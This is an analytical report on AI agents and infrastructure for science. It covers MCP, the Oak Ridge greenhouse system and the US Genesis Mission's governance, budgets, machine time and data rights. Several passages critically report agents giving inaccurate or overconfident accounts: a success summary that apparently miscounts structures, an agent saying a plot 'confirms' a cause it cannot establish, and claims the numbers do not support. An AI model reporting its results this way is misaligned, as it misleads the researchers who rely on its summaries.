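The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting an agent to tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2025, according to *Hierarchical Server Architecture for Agentic Science* (2026). To connect an existing service, someone writes a small program called an MCP server. The server gives the agent a list of tools, describing each one and the inputs it needs. The agent picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server passes the request to the service and returns the result. A server can run for one job and shut down when the job ends, or it can serve a whole computing centre. The same server works with any agent that follows MCP, unlike ChemCrow's custom connections.

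Pan, Chard and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing*, tried this on working research computers. They wrote servers for Globus, the status pages of the centres at Argonne and Berkeley, and several other services. In one test, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 compared the evolution of motor proteins in several bacteria. It checked that both supercomputers were available, downloaded and aligned the protein sequences at Argonne, copied them to Berkeley, and built evolutionary trees at both sites by different methods. The agent also wrote the code that joined these steps, but its detailed instructions included the addresses of both machines, the software on each and the sequence of steps.

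The agents in these tests recovered well from some errors. For example, after requesting a file from the wrong place, an agent would read the error message and try the right one. But agents also repeated mistakes within a session and didn't always finish what they had planned. In a materials test, the paper gives the number of copper structures as 49, while the agent's printed summary gives 50. The summary may come from a different run, but a miscount would be easy to overlook in a report that marks everything as successful.

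Long lists of tools also cause trouble because their descriptions take up space the model needs for the task. Pan and colleagues gave one agent a search tool for a large bioinformatics collection, and the server loaded only the tools that matched. They tested the search with 380 queries and found that it worked better when the index included full documentation as well as names. However, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite national-security guidance that unverified tools loaded on demand can spread the effects of a compromised component.

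Two other weaknesses affected how people used MCP. Pan and colleagues ran their servers on the user's own computer because managing tokens on a shared server was too complicated. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues add that MCP's request-and-reply pattern is poorly suited to scientific jobs that run for days.

A new version released on 28 July 2026 addresses both. It includes an extension called Tasks for long-running work and follows the login standards that companies already use, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *Model Context Protocol Grows Up* describes an option that lets an organisation control who may use each server through its own identity system. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that any copy of a server can now answer any request, whereas a busy server previously had to send each user back to the same session. These changes should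 make shared servers easier for laboratories to run, but laboratories still have to adopt them.

MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent, or A2A, connects agents to one another, including agents from different suppliers or institutions. In the electrolyte search, an agent in Tennessee might need a conductivity measurement from a laboratory in Denmark. With A2A, it could find the Danish laboratory's agent, prove its identity and request the measurement. The Danish agent could then use MCP to operate its own instruments, so the laboratory wouldn't have to give an outside agent direct control of them. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues treat the two protocols as complementary. Institutions can also connect agents without A2A, as Oak Ridge did with a research framework called Academy.

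### One question at Oak Ridge

The greenhouse project shows how these pieces fit together. In spring 2026 its researchers spent 40 days studying 360 pennycress plants, to see how different genetic lines cope with nickel. The Genesis platform supplied five services, and the rest came from elsewhere:

| Supplier | Component | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis platform | Cloud cluster | Runs the chat page and the agent behind it |
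| Genesis platform | Model catalogue | Keeps versions of the image-analysis model |
| Genesis platform | Model gateway | Gives the agent access to language models |
| Genesis platform | Data store | Holds measurements, thumbnails and leaf outlines |
| Genesis platform | Flowcept | Records each step |
| Oak Ridge | S3M | Carries messages between the cloud and Frontier |
| Outside service | Globus | Moves images from the greenhouse to Frontier |
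| Research software | Academy and Parsl | Run the second agent and divide its work among Frontier's processors |
| The project | Plant software | Measures traits and decides what an analysis needs |

Rosendo and colleagues think facilities should keep control of anything that crosses their security boundaries. S3M follows Oak Ridge's rules because Oak Ridge runs it. If the platform ran the message service instead, it would have to establish trust from outside, separately with each facility.

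Suppose a biologist wants to rank some plants by height, using images that no one has analysed yet. She types the request into the chat page. The agent first uses simple keyword rules to classify the request, and uses a language model only if the rules fail. The agent then works out a plan with her.

The confirmed plan goes through S3M to a second agent on Frontier. This agent finds the images and checks whether the file system already holds an outline of each plant, which the software needs to measure it. If outlines are missing, the agent loads the image-analysis model and Parsl submits the work to Frontier's queue. Once the job has run, the software measures the plants, saves the results and returns the ranking to the chat page. Anyone who asks for the same measurements later can get them from the data store.

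Because the project analyses new images every hour, the agent can answer most questions without Frontier, by writing a short program that searches the data store. It uses a description of the data and a list of synonyms, since a biologist is likely to ask about "greenness" when the column has a more technical name. If the program fails, the agent gets the error message and tries to fix the code. The biologist receives the code along with the answer, so she can check what the agent did.

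### How much time it saves

The old method took a scientist about two hours a day for six days. Rosendo and colleagues claim that the new system cuts this analysis time by a factor of roughly 600. Twelve hours divided by 600 is 72 seconds, so it helps to compare that with the times they measured:

| Type of request | Time for one request | Twelve hours divided by that time |
|---|---|---|
| Search of published data | 3–10 seconds | 4,320–14,400 |
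| New analysis, outlines ready | Under 1 minute | More than 720 |
| New outlines for eight plants | About 5 minutes | About 144 |
| New outlines, busy queue | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 6–24 |

The claim is therefore plausible for a biologist who asks between seven and 24 questions about published data, or makes one request with existing outlines, but it doesn't hold for a request that needs new outlines. Processing one image takes about ten seconds, so most of the two-hour wait is time in the queue.

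The factor of 600 also excludes the work Frontier does beforehand. The system processes about 2,000 images a day, which would take about five and a half hours one at a time. Leaving this out is reasonable because computer time is much cheaper than a scientist's time, but the answers are fast mainly because Frontier has already done the computation. This hourly pipeline uses no language model. A conventional program with a searchable table might have saved much of the same time, but the paper compares the system only with manual analysis.

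The people who built the system also evaluated it. They report that biologists expect it to at least double their productivity on work limited by analysis, but this has not been measured. A more useful result is that recording every step added less than 1% to the running time, which removes a common excuse for not keeping records. The platform was unfinished. Flowcept was still being made into a standard service, and other projects could not yet adopt the data store on the same terms.

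### The watering failure

A stronger argument for the system is that biologists get answers while the plants are still growing. On 3 May 2026 a biologist asked it to find plants whose leaf area had fallen by more than 30% between two measurements that day. It found five, which technicians watered after the agent suggested a watering failure. By 11:15 the next morning four had recovered, but plant 28801 was still declining. Under the old method, the biologists would have seen these measurements only after the experiment ended.

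The paper credits the agents with identifying the sudden drop, but the biologist had chosen the threshold and asked for exactly this comparison. The agent contributed a quick search and a possible explanation. The biologist had already told it that bad watering caused the decline, and the next day it replied, overconfidently, that the new plot "confirms" this. Recovery after watering supports the explanation, but a plot of leaf area can't rule out other causes, and the fifth plant hadn't recovered at all.

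Other answers in the paper have similar problems. The paper presents the exchanges as representative of real sessions, not as one verbatim transcript, so its authors presumably chose examples they considered good. In one exchange, the biologist asks for the five plants with the largest leaf area. The agent reports that the top plant, which had received a moderate dose of nickel, is "well above" the control plants, which received none. The top plant measured 110.23 square millimetres and the two controls on the list measured 108.26 and 107.22, a difference of 2 to 3%.

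The agent then recommends two genetic lines as promising for breeding on nickel-rich soil, but the list doesn't support this. Nickel tolerance means keeping leaf area when nickel is present, so the obvious test is to compare plants of the same line with and without it, but each recommended line appears on the list only once. The agent also states that a third line "lacks data" at higher doses, although the list shows only that no plant from that line at those doses made the top five.

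In another exchange, the biologist asks for the phenotypes, or observable traits, of the best plants. The agent answers "BESC-856", which looks like the name of a genetic line. The system checks that names of lines are real and that rankings have the right form. Neither check would catch a real name that doesn't answer the question, or a conclusion that the numbers don't support.

### When a shared service stops

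The greenhouse project relies on central services, so an outage in one can stop part of its work. If the model gateway fails, the hourly analysis continues, but the chat agent stops because all its calls to language models go through the gateway. If the data store falls behind, questions that normally take seconds may need a new analysis. If Flowcept fails, nobody can look up how the system produced a result until Flowcept is running again. The model catalogue is less critical, since Frontier can keep using its local copy of the image-analysis model.

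These problems are small for one greenhouse. If a gateway serving hundreds of projects failed, all their agents would stop at once, including any that were choosing the next step for a running robot. But the gateway's operators would know about the failure immediately and could repair it for everyone in one place.

In a fully federated design, each institution would run its own gateway, data store and records, so a failure in Tennessee wouldn't stop the systems in Illinois. But problems between institutions become much harder to diagnose, as Li and colleagues show with federated learning. This is a way to train a shared model when the partners can't pool their data. A coordinating server sends the same model to every institution. Each one trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the model. The server combines these changes, for example by averaging them, and sends out the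 new version for another round.

If one institution's changes don't arrive, the simplest version of this process has to wait, though some methods avoid this by combining changes as they arrive. The cause could be a crashed job, a long queue or a lost connection. Li and colleagues conclude that no single party can reconstruct what happened, because each facility monitors only its own jobs and the training software has access only to its own logs. The coordinating server also remains a central point of failure, even though the data never leave the institutions.

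Li and colleagues examined whether the American Science Cloud could support this kind of training and found that, of the services needed, it fully provides only identity. Reliable job scheduling exists at some of DOE's leading computing centres, and the gateway lets projects use models but not save new versions of them. The group helped develop the training software it recommends adding, so it has an interest in finding a gap, but it describes the missing services specifically enough for others to check.

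The American Science Cloud accurately describes itself as both integrated and federated. The login and gateway are central, while each laboratory keeps its own machines, queues and firewall. The system can therefore have the problems of both designs. A gateway outage can stop many projects, and when a job disappears between two laboratories, staff at both may look for it in the wrong place. Local copies of essential models help during an outage, provided someone keeps them up to date. Shared monitoring would help staff trace lost jobs, but laboratories would have to agree to show each other more of what happens on their machines.

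### The community's own scorecard

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues assessed the field against 14 milestones from a roadmap published a year earlier. They rated none as fully met, six as partly met, seven as open and one as reframed.

The six partly met milestones include common instrument interfaces, workflows that cross institutions, and networks in which agents discover one another. The reframed milestone, on standard interfaces between agents from different suppliers, originally named specific protocols. The group rewrote it around MCP and A2A once those began to gain adoption.

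Two of the seven open milestones are about education. The other five depend on institutions working together: a shared, fault-tolerant computing system, a national framework for instruments, a federated data system, a way to combine knowledge across facilities, and secure coordination between agents in under a second. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues conclude that work close to the AI models has advanced fastest, while work that needs agreement between institutions has mostly lagged.

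The ratings are provisional, and the group was largely rating its own community's progress. Two of its members also helped write the Oak Ridge paper. Self-assessment usually inflates results, so a scorecard with no completed milestones is fairly believable. It may even be too generous for some regions, because the roadmap assumes fast connections between laboratories and computing centres, which the same group reports Europe doesn't yet have.

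## Who runs the platforms and chooses the problems

Institutions that share machines have to decide who may use them and for what, and how they decide depends largely on who owns the platform. In a national mission, a government builds the platform and sets its goals. In a federation, the members keep their own machines and follow common rules. In a company, management decides who uses the platform and for what.

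| | National mission | Federation | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Genesis Mission | The European battery network | Lila Sciences |
| Who admits users | The government department in charge | Each member, under common rules | Management |
| Who allots machine time | The department and its laboratories | Each member, for its own machines | Management |
| Who picks the problems | Officials choose the topics, and researchers propose projects to fit | The researchers taking part | Management or paying customers |

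The forms overlap. DOE's user facilities still run their own machines, for example, so parts of the Genesis Mission work like a federation.

### Who is in charge of the Genesis Mission

The executive order of 24 November 2025 divides authority between two officials. The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, builds and operates the platform and sets priorities within the Department of Energy. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who also heads the White House science office, provides "general leadership", which in practice means coordinating the other agencies and issuing guidance to keep the mission in line with national objectives. The order lets Wright put a senior political appointee in charge of daily operations. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

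Because authority is split this way, accounts differ on who leads. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the effort as "led by the White House", while journalists usually call it DOE-led. The order supports both descriptions. DOE has the machines but can't direct NASA or the Department of Defense to join. Kratsios at least has the job of bringing them together.

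The order requires the platform to provide six things, as far as practicable:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI frameworks, including agents
- tools for prediction, simulation and design
- foundation models for particular sciences
- secure access to datasets
- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing

This is broader than the platforms described so far because it includes manufacturing, while they stop once they have a result. The order also makes Wright responsible for deciding how to vet users, and it calls for the "highest standards" without defining them.

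DOE starts the process of choosing problems. Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges of national importance, in fields that had to include manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. Kratsios then had 30 days to review the list and expand it with other agencies. Wright updates it each year in consultation with Kratsios and the agencies. Scientists outside government take part later, when they propose projects, and the order does not require anyone to consult them about the list.

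DOE announced 26 challenges in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission* (2026) mentions finding quantum algorithms with AI, using historic nuclear data and expanding the electricity grid. By July there were 33, though some additions were narrower versions of existing challenges, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The new ones include speeding up the design of weapons components and searching decades of space data.

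Although officials wrote the list, it seems fairly broad and includes basic science. One project that DOE funded in October 2026, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, will use AI to speed up calculations about quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. That work seems unlikely to have industrial uses any time soon.

Political control can also affect which models researchers can use. In March 2026, FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* reported that Anthropic, one of the first companies to join, no longer appeared among the collaborators on the Genesis website. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Department of Defense, and DOE said it was reviewing all its uses of the company's technology "as directed by President Trump". A laboratory that had built its agent around Claude could have lost access to the model for reasons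 unrelated to its research.

### The deadlines and what followed

The order set its deadlines in days from signing. These are the ones that can be compared with public events:

| Due | Requirement | What happened in public |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | DOE lists at least 20 challenges | DOE announced 26 in February |
| 22 July 2026 | DOE reviews robotic laboratories | DOE's main announcement that day did not mention the review |
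| 21 August 2026 | DOE seeks to show the platform working on at least one challenge | DOE showed a pre-recorded video on 22 July |
| 24 November 2026 | DOE reports to the President | DOE released a progress report that month |

DOE also had to identify available computers by late February. By late March, it had to identify a first set of data and models and produce a plan for adding other datasets securely. The order does not require DOE to publish any of this, or the review of robotic laboratories, so outsiders can't easily check whether DOE met every deadline.

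The July demonstration came a month early. FedScoop reported that the audience filled a room in Washington and waited through several delays and false starts for what turned out to be a video. Some were slightly disappointed, while others were glad to see a project still in progress. The narrator promised that a researcher could choose a model, create a key and start work without waiting for procurement.

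A video of what a platform is meant to do doesn't show that a new user could do the same that afternoon. The Oak Ridge greenhouse is better evidence because its biologists were already using the platform that spring, but it was only one project.

The review of robotic laboratories, a part of the platform that still needs a lot of work, was due on the day of the summit. Gil said in November that upgrading scientific instruments was "not yet done", according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A published review would show how many of DOE's robots an AI agent could use, which is hard to learn any other way.

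The annual report has to cover the platform's status, users, partnerships and results, including "measurable scientific advances". It goes to the President through Kratsios and the White House budget director, and the order does not require this report to be published either. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a public progress report for the first anniversary and a letter from Gil to colleagues, but doesn't identify either as the report to the President. It is therefore unclear whether DOE submitted that report on time.

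The achievements in that account are mostly counts: 300 teams, 33 challenges and more than 70 partners. These show that the mission has attracted a lot of interest, but they don't measure progress towards its goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade, because a team is counted whether or not it discovers anything.

### What the budget figures count

Officials and journalists quote several large sums for the Genesis Mission, and adding them together would count some money twice:

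| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | DOE awards to develop the platform and its AI | Announced in December 2025 |
| $293 million | Original budget for teams working on the challenges | Competition opened in March 2026 |
| $434 million | The 297 team awards of the first year | Announced by October 2026 |
| Over $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies | Announced in July 2026 |
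| $1.2 billion | Request for DOE's AI and quantum office in 2027 | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| $467.8 million | Ceiling for Genesis work in three DOE offices in 2027 | Senate draft |

The competition offered small teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large teams more money for three years. Researchers submitted more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. DOE selected 278 of them in July. Most awards went to small teams, but the largest was for a three-year, $60 million project to build and run nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply.

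Universities lead 168 of the first Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies are much more common as partners, making up 157 of the 342 institutions involved. Selection only started negotiations, and the department kept the right to withdraw before it paid anything.

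In October DOE added 12 large projects worth $159 million and six small ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297. The July and October awards come to 296, and the missing one may be GridFM 2.0, an electricity-grid project that ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists among earlier awards. ("Super Intelligence" is the term DOE now uses where its July announcement had "AI".)

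UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, which relays a Science News report, values all 297 awards at $434 million, almost 50% more than the original budget. UA.News calls this first-year spending, but the large projects run for three years, so the teams will probably spend much of it later. The October awards average about $13 million each. FedScoop had reported in March that large teams would get three to five times as much as small ones, or less than $4 million each, so either the plan changed or that description was wrong.

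The $5 billion is a much looser figure that covers research awards, funding competitions and other contributions from many agencies, so DOE does not have $5 billion to spend on the platform. FedScoop reported that the Department of Defense expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. That would be about 30% of the $5 billion, most of it for a budget year that had not started when the White House announced the figure. Companies have separately pledged $2.5 billion, largely as computing and access to models.

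### What Congress has decided so far

An executive order can't provide new money by itself, as the legal research group LawAI notes, so the size of the mission depends on funding from Congress. The White House requested $1.2 billion in 2027 funding for a DOE office covering AI and quantum computing. Both chambers rejected the request, though not the mission itself.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft energy bill on 12 November. FedScoop reported that the draft limits Genesis work to about $467.8 million across three existing offices. This is 39% of the amount requested for the new office, but the comparison is rough because that office would also have paid for quantum research. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $8.525 billion for DOE's Office of Science, $125 million more than in 2026, and said support for AI, including Genesis, would rise.

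In late November the House and Senate still had not agreed on the bill. DOE was operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law that expires at midnight on 11 December 2026. Chuck Fleischmann, a Republican congressman from Tennessee, said in October that he expected the bill to pass before then, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. If it doesn't, Congress will need another temporary law to avoid a gap in funding.

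Gil told FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding" and that he has no bigger priority than Congress. He also described Genesis as a decade-long project. Congress normally decides DOE's budget one year at a time, so a laboratory that rebuilds its instruments for the platform is relying on several years of funding that Congress has not yet approved.

### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

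Most of DOE's Genesis money is not new, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by IFP, a think tank in Washington. Most of it comes from DOE's regular annual budget, including money for work that the Office of Science was already funding, or from money that the national laboratories normally use for research they choose themselves. Some comes from the large tax and spending law of 2025.

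DOE may have given a new name to AI projects it would have funded anyway, in which case nobody has lost anything. Or it may have moved money from ordinary grants, leaving less for researchers whose work has nothing to do with AI. Some of the work was already under way, which suggests at least some renaming but doesn't rule out that DOE also moved money.

The most specific complaints concern nuclear physics. Almeida (2026), writing on a software vendor's blog, claims physicists learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third, with the money going to Genesis. Congress had rejected a 7% cut to the Office of Science, so on this account DOE itself decided on the reductions.

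Another article from the same vendor, Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, makes a milder claim. It describes an 18% cut in grant money, with another 10% redirected to Genesis, and concludes that about a third of the nuclear physicists whose grants expire in 2026 will not have them renewed. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than losing a third of a budget. Genesis also accounts for the smaller part of the shortfall on these figures. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, particularly when its two articles disagree about how much the physicists lost.

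In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. The overall budget offers some support for his position. Office of Science funding reached $8.4 billion in the mission's first year, and even if all $320 million for developing the platform came from that budget, it would be less than 4% of the total.

But a healthy total doesn't show how DOE divides the money, which is the point in dispute. Scientists might hardly notice a 4% cut spread evenly across every field, but the same amount taken from one or two small programmes could end many grants. Comparing how many ordinary grants DOE renewed in each field before and after November 2025 would resolve most of the dispute.

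Gil has also denied that physicists must switch to AI. In February he told FedScoop that DOE was asking them "to take AI very seriously" in their own fields (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). The request is reasonable, since AI may well help with many of their problems, but a physicist whose grant is about to expire could still take it as advice to include AI in the next proposal.

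Some of the distrust began with a reorganisation that DOE announced four days before Trump signed the order. In a two-paragraph press release, DOE introduced an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum and an Office of Fusion. Adrian Cho reported that scientists feared DOE would create both offices from parts of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences.

The 2027 request did little to calm those fears. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the White House asked for $8.38 billion for all the offices under Gil, an increase of $116 million. If that total included the $1.2 billion for AI and quantum, the other offices would have had to give up nearly $1.1 billion, through cuts or transfers of existing programmes. Congress has prevented this for now by rejecting the request.

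Other critics support Genesis but object to cuts elsewhere. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman, welcomed the mission at a House hearing but warned that cancelled grants and dismissed scientists would weaken it. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official who was worried by a proposed 55% cut to the National Science Foundation (NSF). The cut would reduce NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. That one-year reduction of $4.8 billion is nearly as much as all the agencies together have pledged to Genesis.

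### Public programmes with other owners

The NSF's programmable cloud laboratories would stay with the institutions that host them, forming a federation with a public funder. The host looks after the robots, the NSF pays for common standards, and researchers don't need to work on problems from a national list.

The NSF is also becoming part of Genesis. At the July summit it announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds that will run Genesis-related experiments, and $100 million for preparing datasets. A laboratory could therefore have to serve both its own users and a national mission. Someone will have to decide who goes first when both need the same robot, and that decision will be better evidence of who controls the laboratory than its ownership is.

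The European Union has chosen a looser arrangement called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the European Commission proposed in its October 2025 strategy for AI in science. RAISE is a virtual institute, meaning it pools computing, data, researchers and funding from existing institutions instead of building a new one. The Commission launched a pilot that November with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

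Horizon Europe usually chooses topics centrally, after discussion with member states, and then asks independent experts to score the proposals. RAISE's machines are therefore more federated than its choice of problems. It also starts with much less money than Genesis, and its members have to agree on more, but no single government could easily redirect it after an election.

The UK government published an AI for Science Strategy in November 2025 with five priority fields: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials, medical research and quantum technology. Several bodies choose the projects. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, runs competitions for time on national supercomputers. ARIA, an agency for high-risk research, lets individual programme directors back ideas that a committee might reject. This lets people with different tastes choose problems, but a team that needs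 both a robot and a supercomputer may have to persuade more than one body.

China's State Council put science first among the areas in its "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025. The guideline calls for scientific foundation models, smarter large research facilities and shared, high-quality datasets. It directs ministries and provinces rather than creating one national platform, so separate institutions build the systems. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, produced SCP, a protocol for connecting agents to laboratories.

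### Companies that own the whole platform

Managers at Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs can choose a problem and have robots working on it the same day. If the first results are poor, they can drop it without explaining why to reviewers. Neither company has a list of national challenges or has to give outside researchers machine time.

Lila's funding of about half a billion dollars is more than all 297 Genesis team awards combined. Periodic's $300 million is slightly more than DOE's original budget for the whole competition. A company can also spend its money on a single laboratory, whereas DOE has divided its awards among hundreds of teams. But these figures understate the Genesis teams' resources, because the teams can also use supercomputers and instruments that taxpayers bought years ago.

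Investors expect a return, which affects the choice of problems. A company might spend two years of robot time on a better battery electrolyte because it could earn money from the result. A careful study showing that a popular additive does nothing would be useful to everyone in the field but hard to sell. Public platforms are more likely to do that kind of work, although a mission that has to impress Congress every year may also be reluctant to do it.

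Cloud laboratories give customers more say. A customer of Emerald or Ginkgo chooses the experiment and pays for it, so a small university group can test an unfashionable idea if it has the money. The owner still decides which instruments to buy and which experiments to refuse. It can also raise prices or close, and a customer whose experiments exist only as code for that laboratory would then have to translate the code to use another one.

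### Who gets time on the machines

At most user facilities, researchers submit proposals for time, outside reviewers score them on scientific merit, and staff schedule the best ones. Time is normally free for researchers who will publish their results. On the largest supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, DOE allots up to 60% of the time through a reviewed competition called INCITE. A smaller programme gives more weight to DOE's own priorities, and the laboratories' directors hold back a share for other uses. DOE therefore already allocates some time by mission, and Genesis extends this practice to projects that use many kinds of machine.

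Peer review gives a chance to ideas that no official has thought of. It also makes favouritism harder, because the reviewers usually have no stake in the facility's budget. But it often takes months, and each review usually covers only one facility. Suppose a project needs an X-ray source, a robotic laboratory and a supercomputer, and each facility accepts one proposal in three. If the decisions are independent, the project has a one-in-27 chance of getting all three. Even if it does, the three periods of machine time may not overlap.

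Closed loops create another difficulty for reviewers, because nobody knows in advance which experiments the software will choose. For the electrolyte search, a reviewer would have to judge the search space, the method for choosing mixtures, the number of tests and the rule for stopping, instead of a list of mixtures. Reviewers could do this, but the facility's application form would have to ask for that information.

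When access is allocated by mission, one decision can cover several facilities. DOE says that teams selected for Genesis get access to the platform, including agent software, AI models and supercomputers at its laboratories. But researchers must first fit their project to one of the 33 challenges. A researcher looking for a better electrolyte could probably present the work as manufacturing or critical materials, while one with an equally good idea about bird migration would have more trouble finding a match.

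Genesis still uses a form of peer review. DOE judged the applications on criteria including scientific merit, technical feasibility and cost-effectiveness. The reviewers could compare one fusion project with another, but they had no way to say that fusion had received too much support and an omitted field too little. Wright and Kratsios make that choice, and a researcher who disagrees has no obvious way to appeal.

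A fairly simple compromise would divide each machine's time in advance, with one share for national challenges, another for open competition and a small reserve for urgent work. DOE already divides time on its supercomputers roughly this way. The reserve would matter more for robots, because a delay can spoil a sample or, as at Ginkgo, change the experiment.

Dividing time among users becomes harder as more of them arrive, and the Genesis Mission has added hundreds of teams to a system that already had queues. The House bill would help by paying for more operating hours at DOE's experimental facilities. If capacity still grows more slowly than demand, ordinary users will wait longer or get less time, even if nobody cuts their grants. DOE could make this visible by publishing how many hours on each machine go to Genesis projects.

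## Scientific data: preparation, access and ownership

A team with plenty of computing time can still be held back by a lack of suitable training data. In July 2025 the White House promised to build the world's largest and best AI-ready scientific datasets and called them a "national strategic asset", according to Hendrix's *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (2025). Data is AI-ready when somebody has cleaned, described and documented it well enough for a model to train on it or an agent to use it correctly. Data that anyone can download may still need much of this work.

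### Four rows of measurements

Suppose a laboratory working on electrolytes puts this table online (the numbers are invented):

| Sample | Salt | Conductivity | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 25 |
| A2 | 1.2 | 0.0102 | 298 |
| A3 | 1.0 | 6.9 | |
| A4 | 3.0 | | 25 |

A colleague had recorded row A2 in siemens and kelvin instead of millisiemens and Celsius. The people who made the table could probably read it without trouble, but a model would treat A2 as a liquid that barely conducts at 298°C. After conversion, A2 is an ordinary mixture at room temperature.

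A1 and A3 have the same recipe, but their conductivities differ by 30%. The missing temperature explains the difference. A log from the cooling chamber shows that A3 was at 5°C. Without the log, a Gaussian process would treat the difference as random error, which would make its predictions less certain for every similar recipe.

The blank in A4 could mean that the meter failed, that nobody took the measurement or that someone lost the result, but the laboratory notebook records that the salt didn't dissolve. Many laboratories would delete this row before publishing because it contains no result, and an optimiser trained on the remaining rows would have no data showing that very salty mixtures can fail. Failures can also be useful to people. In the Gemini chemistry project, they led chemists to the incompatible ingredients.

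The repaired table is longer but much safer to use:

| Sample | Salt (mol/L) | Conductivity (mS/cm) | Temperature (°C) | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 25 | |
| A2 | 1.2 | 10.2 | 25 | Units converted |
| A3 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 5 | Temperature from chamber log |
| A4 | 3.0 | None | 25 | Salt did not dissolve |

It also needs metadata, which is information about the data, such as the solvent, the instrument and the date of its last calibration. If a robot made the mixtures, the file should record both the amounts the software requested and the amounts the robot dispensed. Each version also needs a label. If the laboratory finds that its meter read 5% too high and corrects A1 from 9.8 to 9.3, two groups could train on different versions of the dataset and get different models, and without version labels they might not know why.

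One person can repair four rows of data in an afternoon, but repairing four million takes software and people who remember what happened in the laboratory, and some of the context will have been lost. Foster (2026), in *Data Challenges Facing the Genesis Mission*, therefore argues for capturing provenance while an experiment runs instead of reconstructing it later. He was writing for Globus, which provides software that does this, but the Oak Ridge greenhouse supports his argument because recording every step there hardly slowed the work.

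People still have to prepare older data. In *Accelerating AI Innovation with Data Governance Principles for Federally Funded Research*, Marcum (2026) argues that universities can't leave this work to individual researchers. He wants universities to pay for data librarians and repositories, and to count a well-prepared dataset as an academic achievement alongside a paper. That seems right, because a young scientist who spends six months repairing a dataset currently has little to show a hiring committee.

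### Four rights in one dataset

People often talk about "access" to data as if it were a single permission, but it can include four:

- **Seeing the data** means reading the rows, which usually makes it possible to copy them.
- **Computing on it without copying** means sending a program to the data and getting back only an answer, such as an average.
- **Training a model on it** means storing patterns from the data in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
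- **Owning what results** covers new inventions, models and datasets.

A data owner can give permission to read data, compute on it or train a model on it, each without the others. A hospital might let a researcher calculate average survival times but not read a patient's record. A publisher might let everyone read a table but forbid companies to train on it. Training has more lasting effects than ordinary computing, because what a model has learned is hard to remove even after a laboratory cancels the researcher's login.

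Suppose a battery company trains a model inside the Genesis platform on measurements that taxpayers funded. It never downloads the data, but when the project ends, it takes the model's weights with it. The company's permission to compute and train doesn't settle who owns those weights, which contain much of what made the data valuable to the company.

If a company trains a model on measurements that were already free to download, the public loses little, because any rival could train a similar model. The case is harder to judge if a laboratory holds unpublished data and lets only chosen partners train on it. Whether a partner company can then sell its model depends on its agreement with the laboratory.

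### What the Genesis order leaves to DOE

The order in the Federal Register requires secure access to proprietary, federal and open datasets, and to synthetic data generated by DOE's computers, all subject to existing law on secrecy, privacy and intellectual property. DOE had to address metadata and provenance for the first datasets. Provenance is particularly important for synthetic data, because a model can't distinguish simulated values from real measurements without it.

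The order mostly leaves the ownership rules for DOE to write. DOE must produce standard agreements for using data and sharing models, and set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for inventions from "AI-directed experiments". It must also vet outside partners, who have to meet uniform rules on data access and cybersecurity. The order gives no deadlines for these policies.

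Soon after Trump signed the order, the lawyers Szewczyk and Mechling (2025), in *A National AI Platform Takes Shape*, advised companies to expect detailed questions about where their data came from and how others may use it. They also warned that agreements might limit what a company could do with anything derived from shared data.

### What the award terms provide

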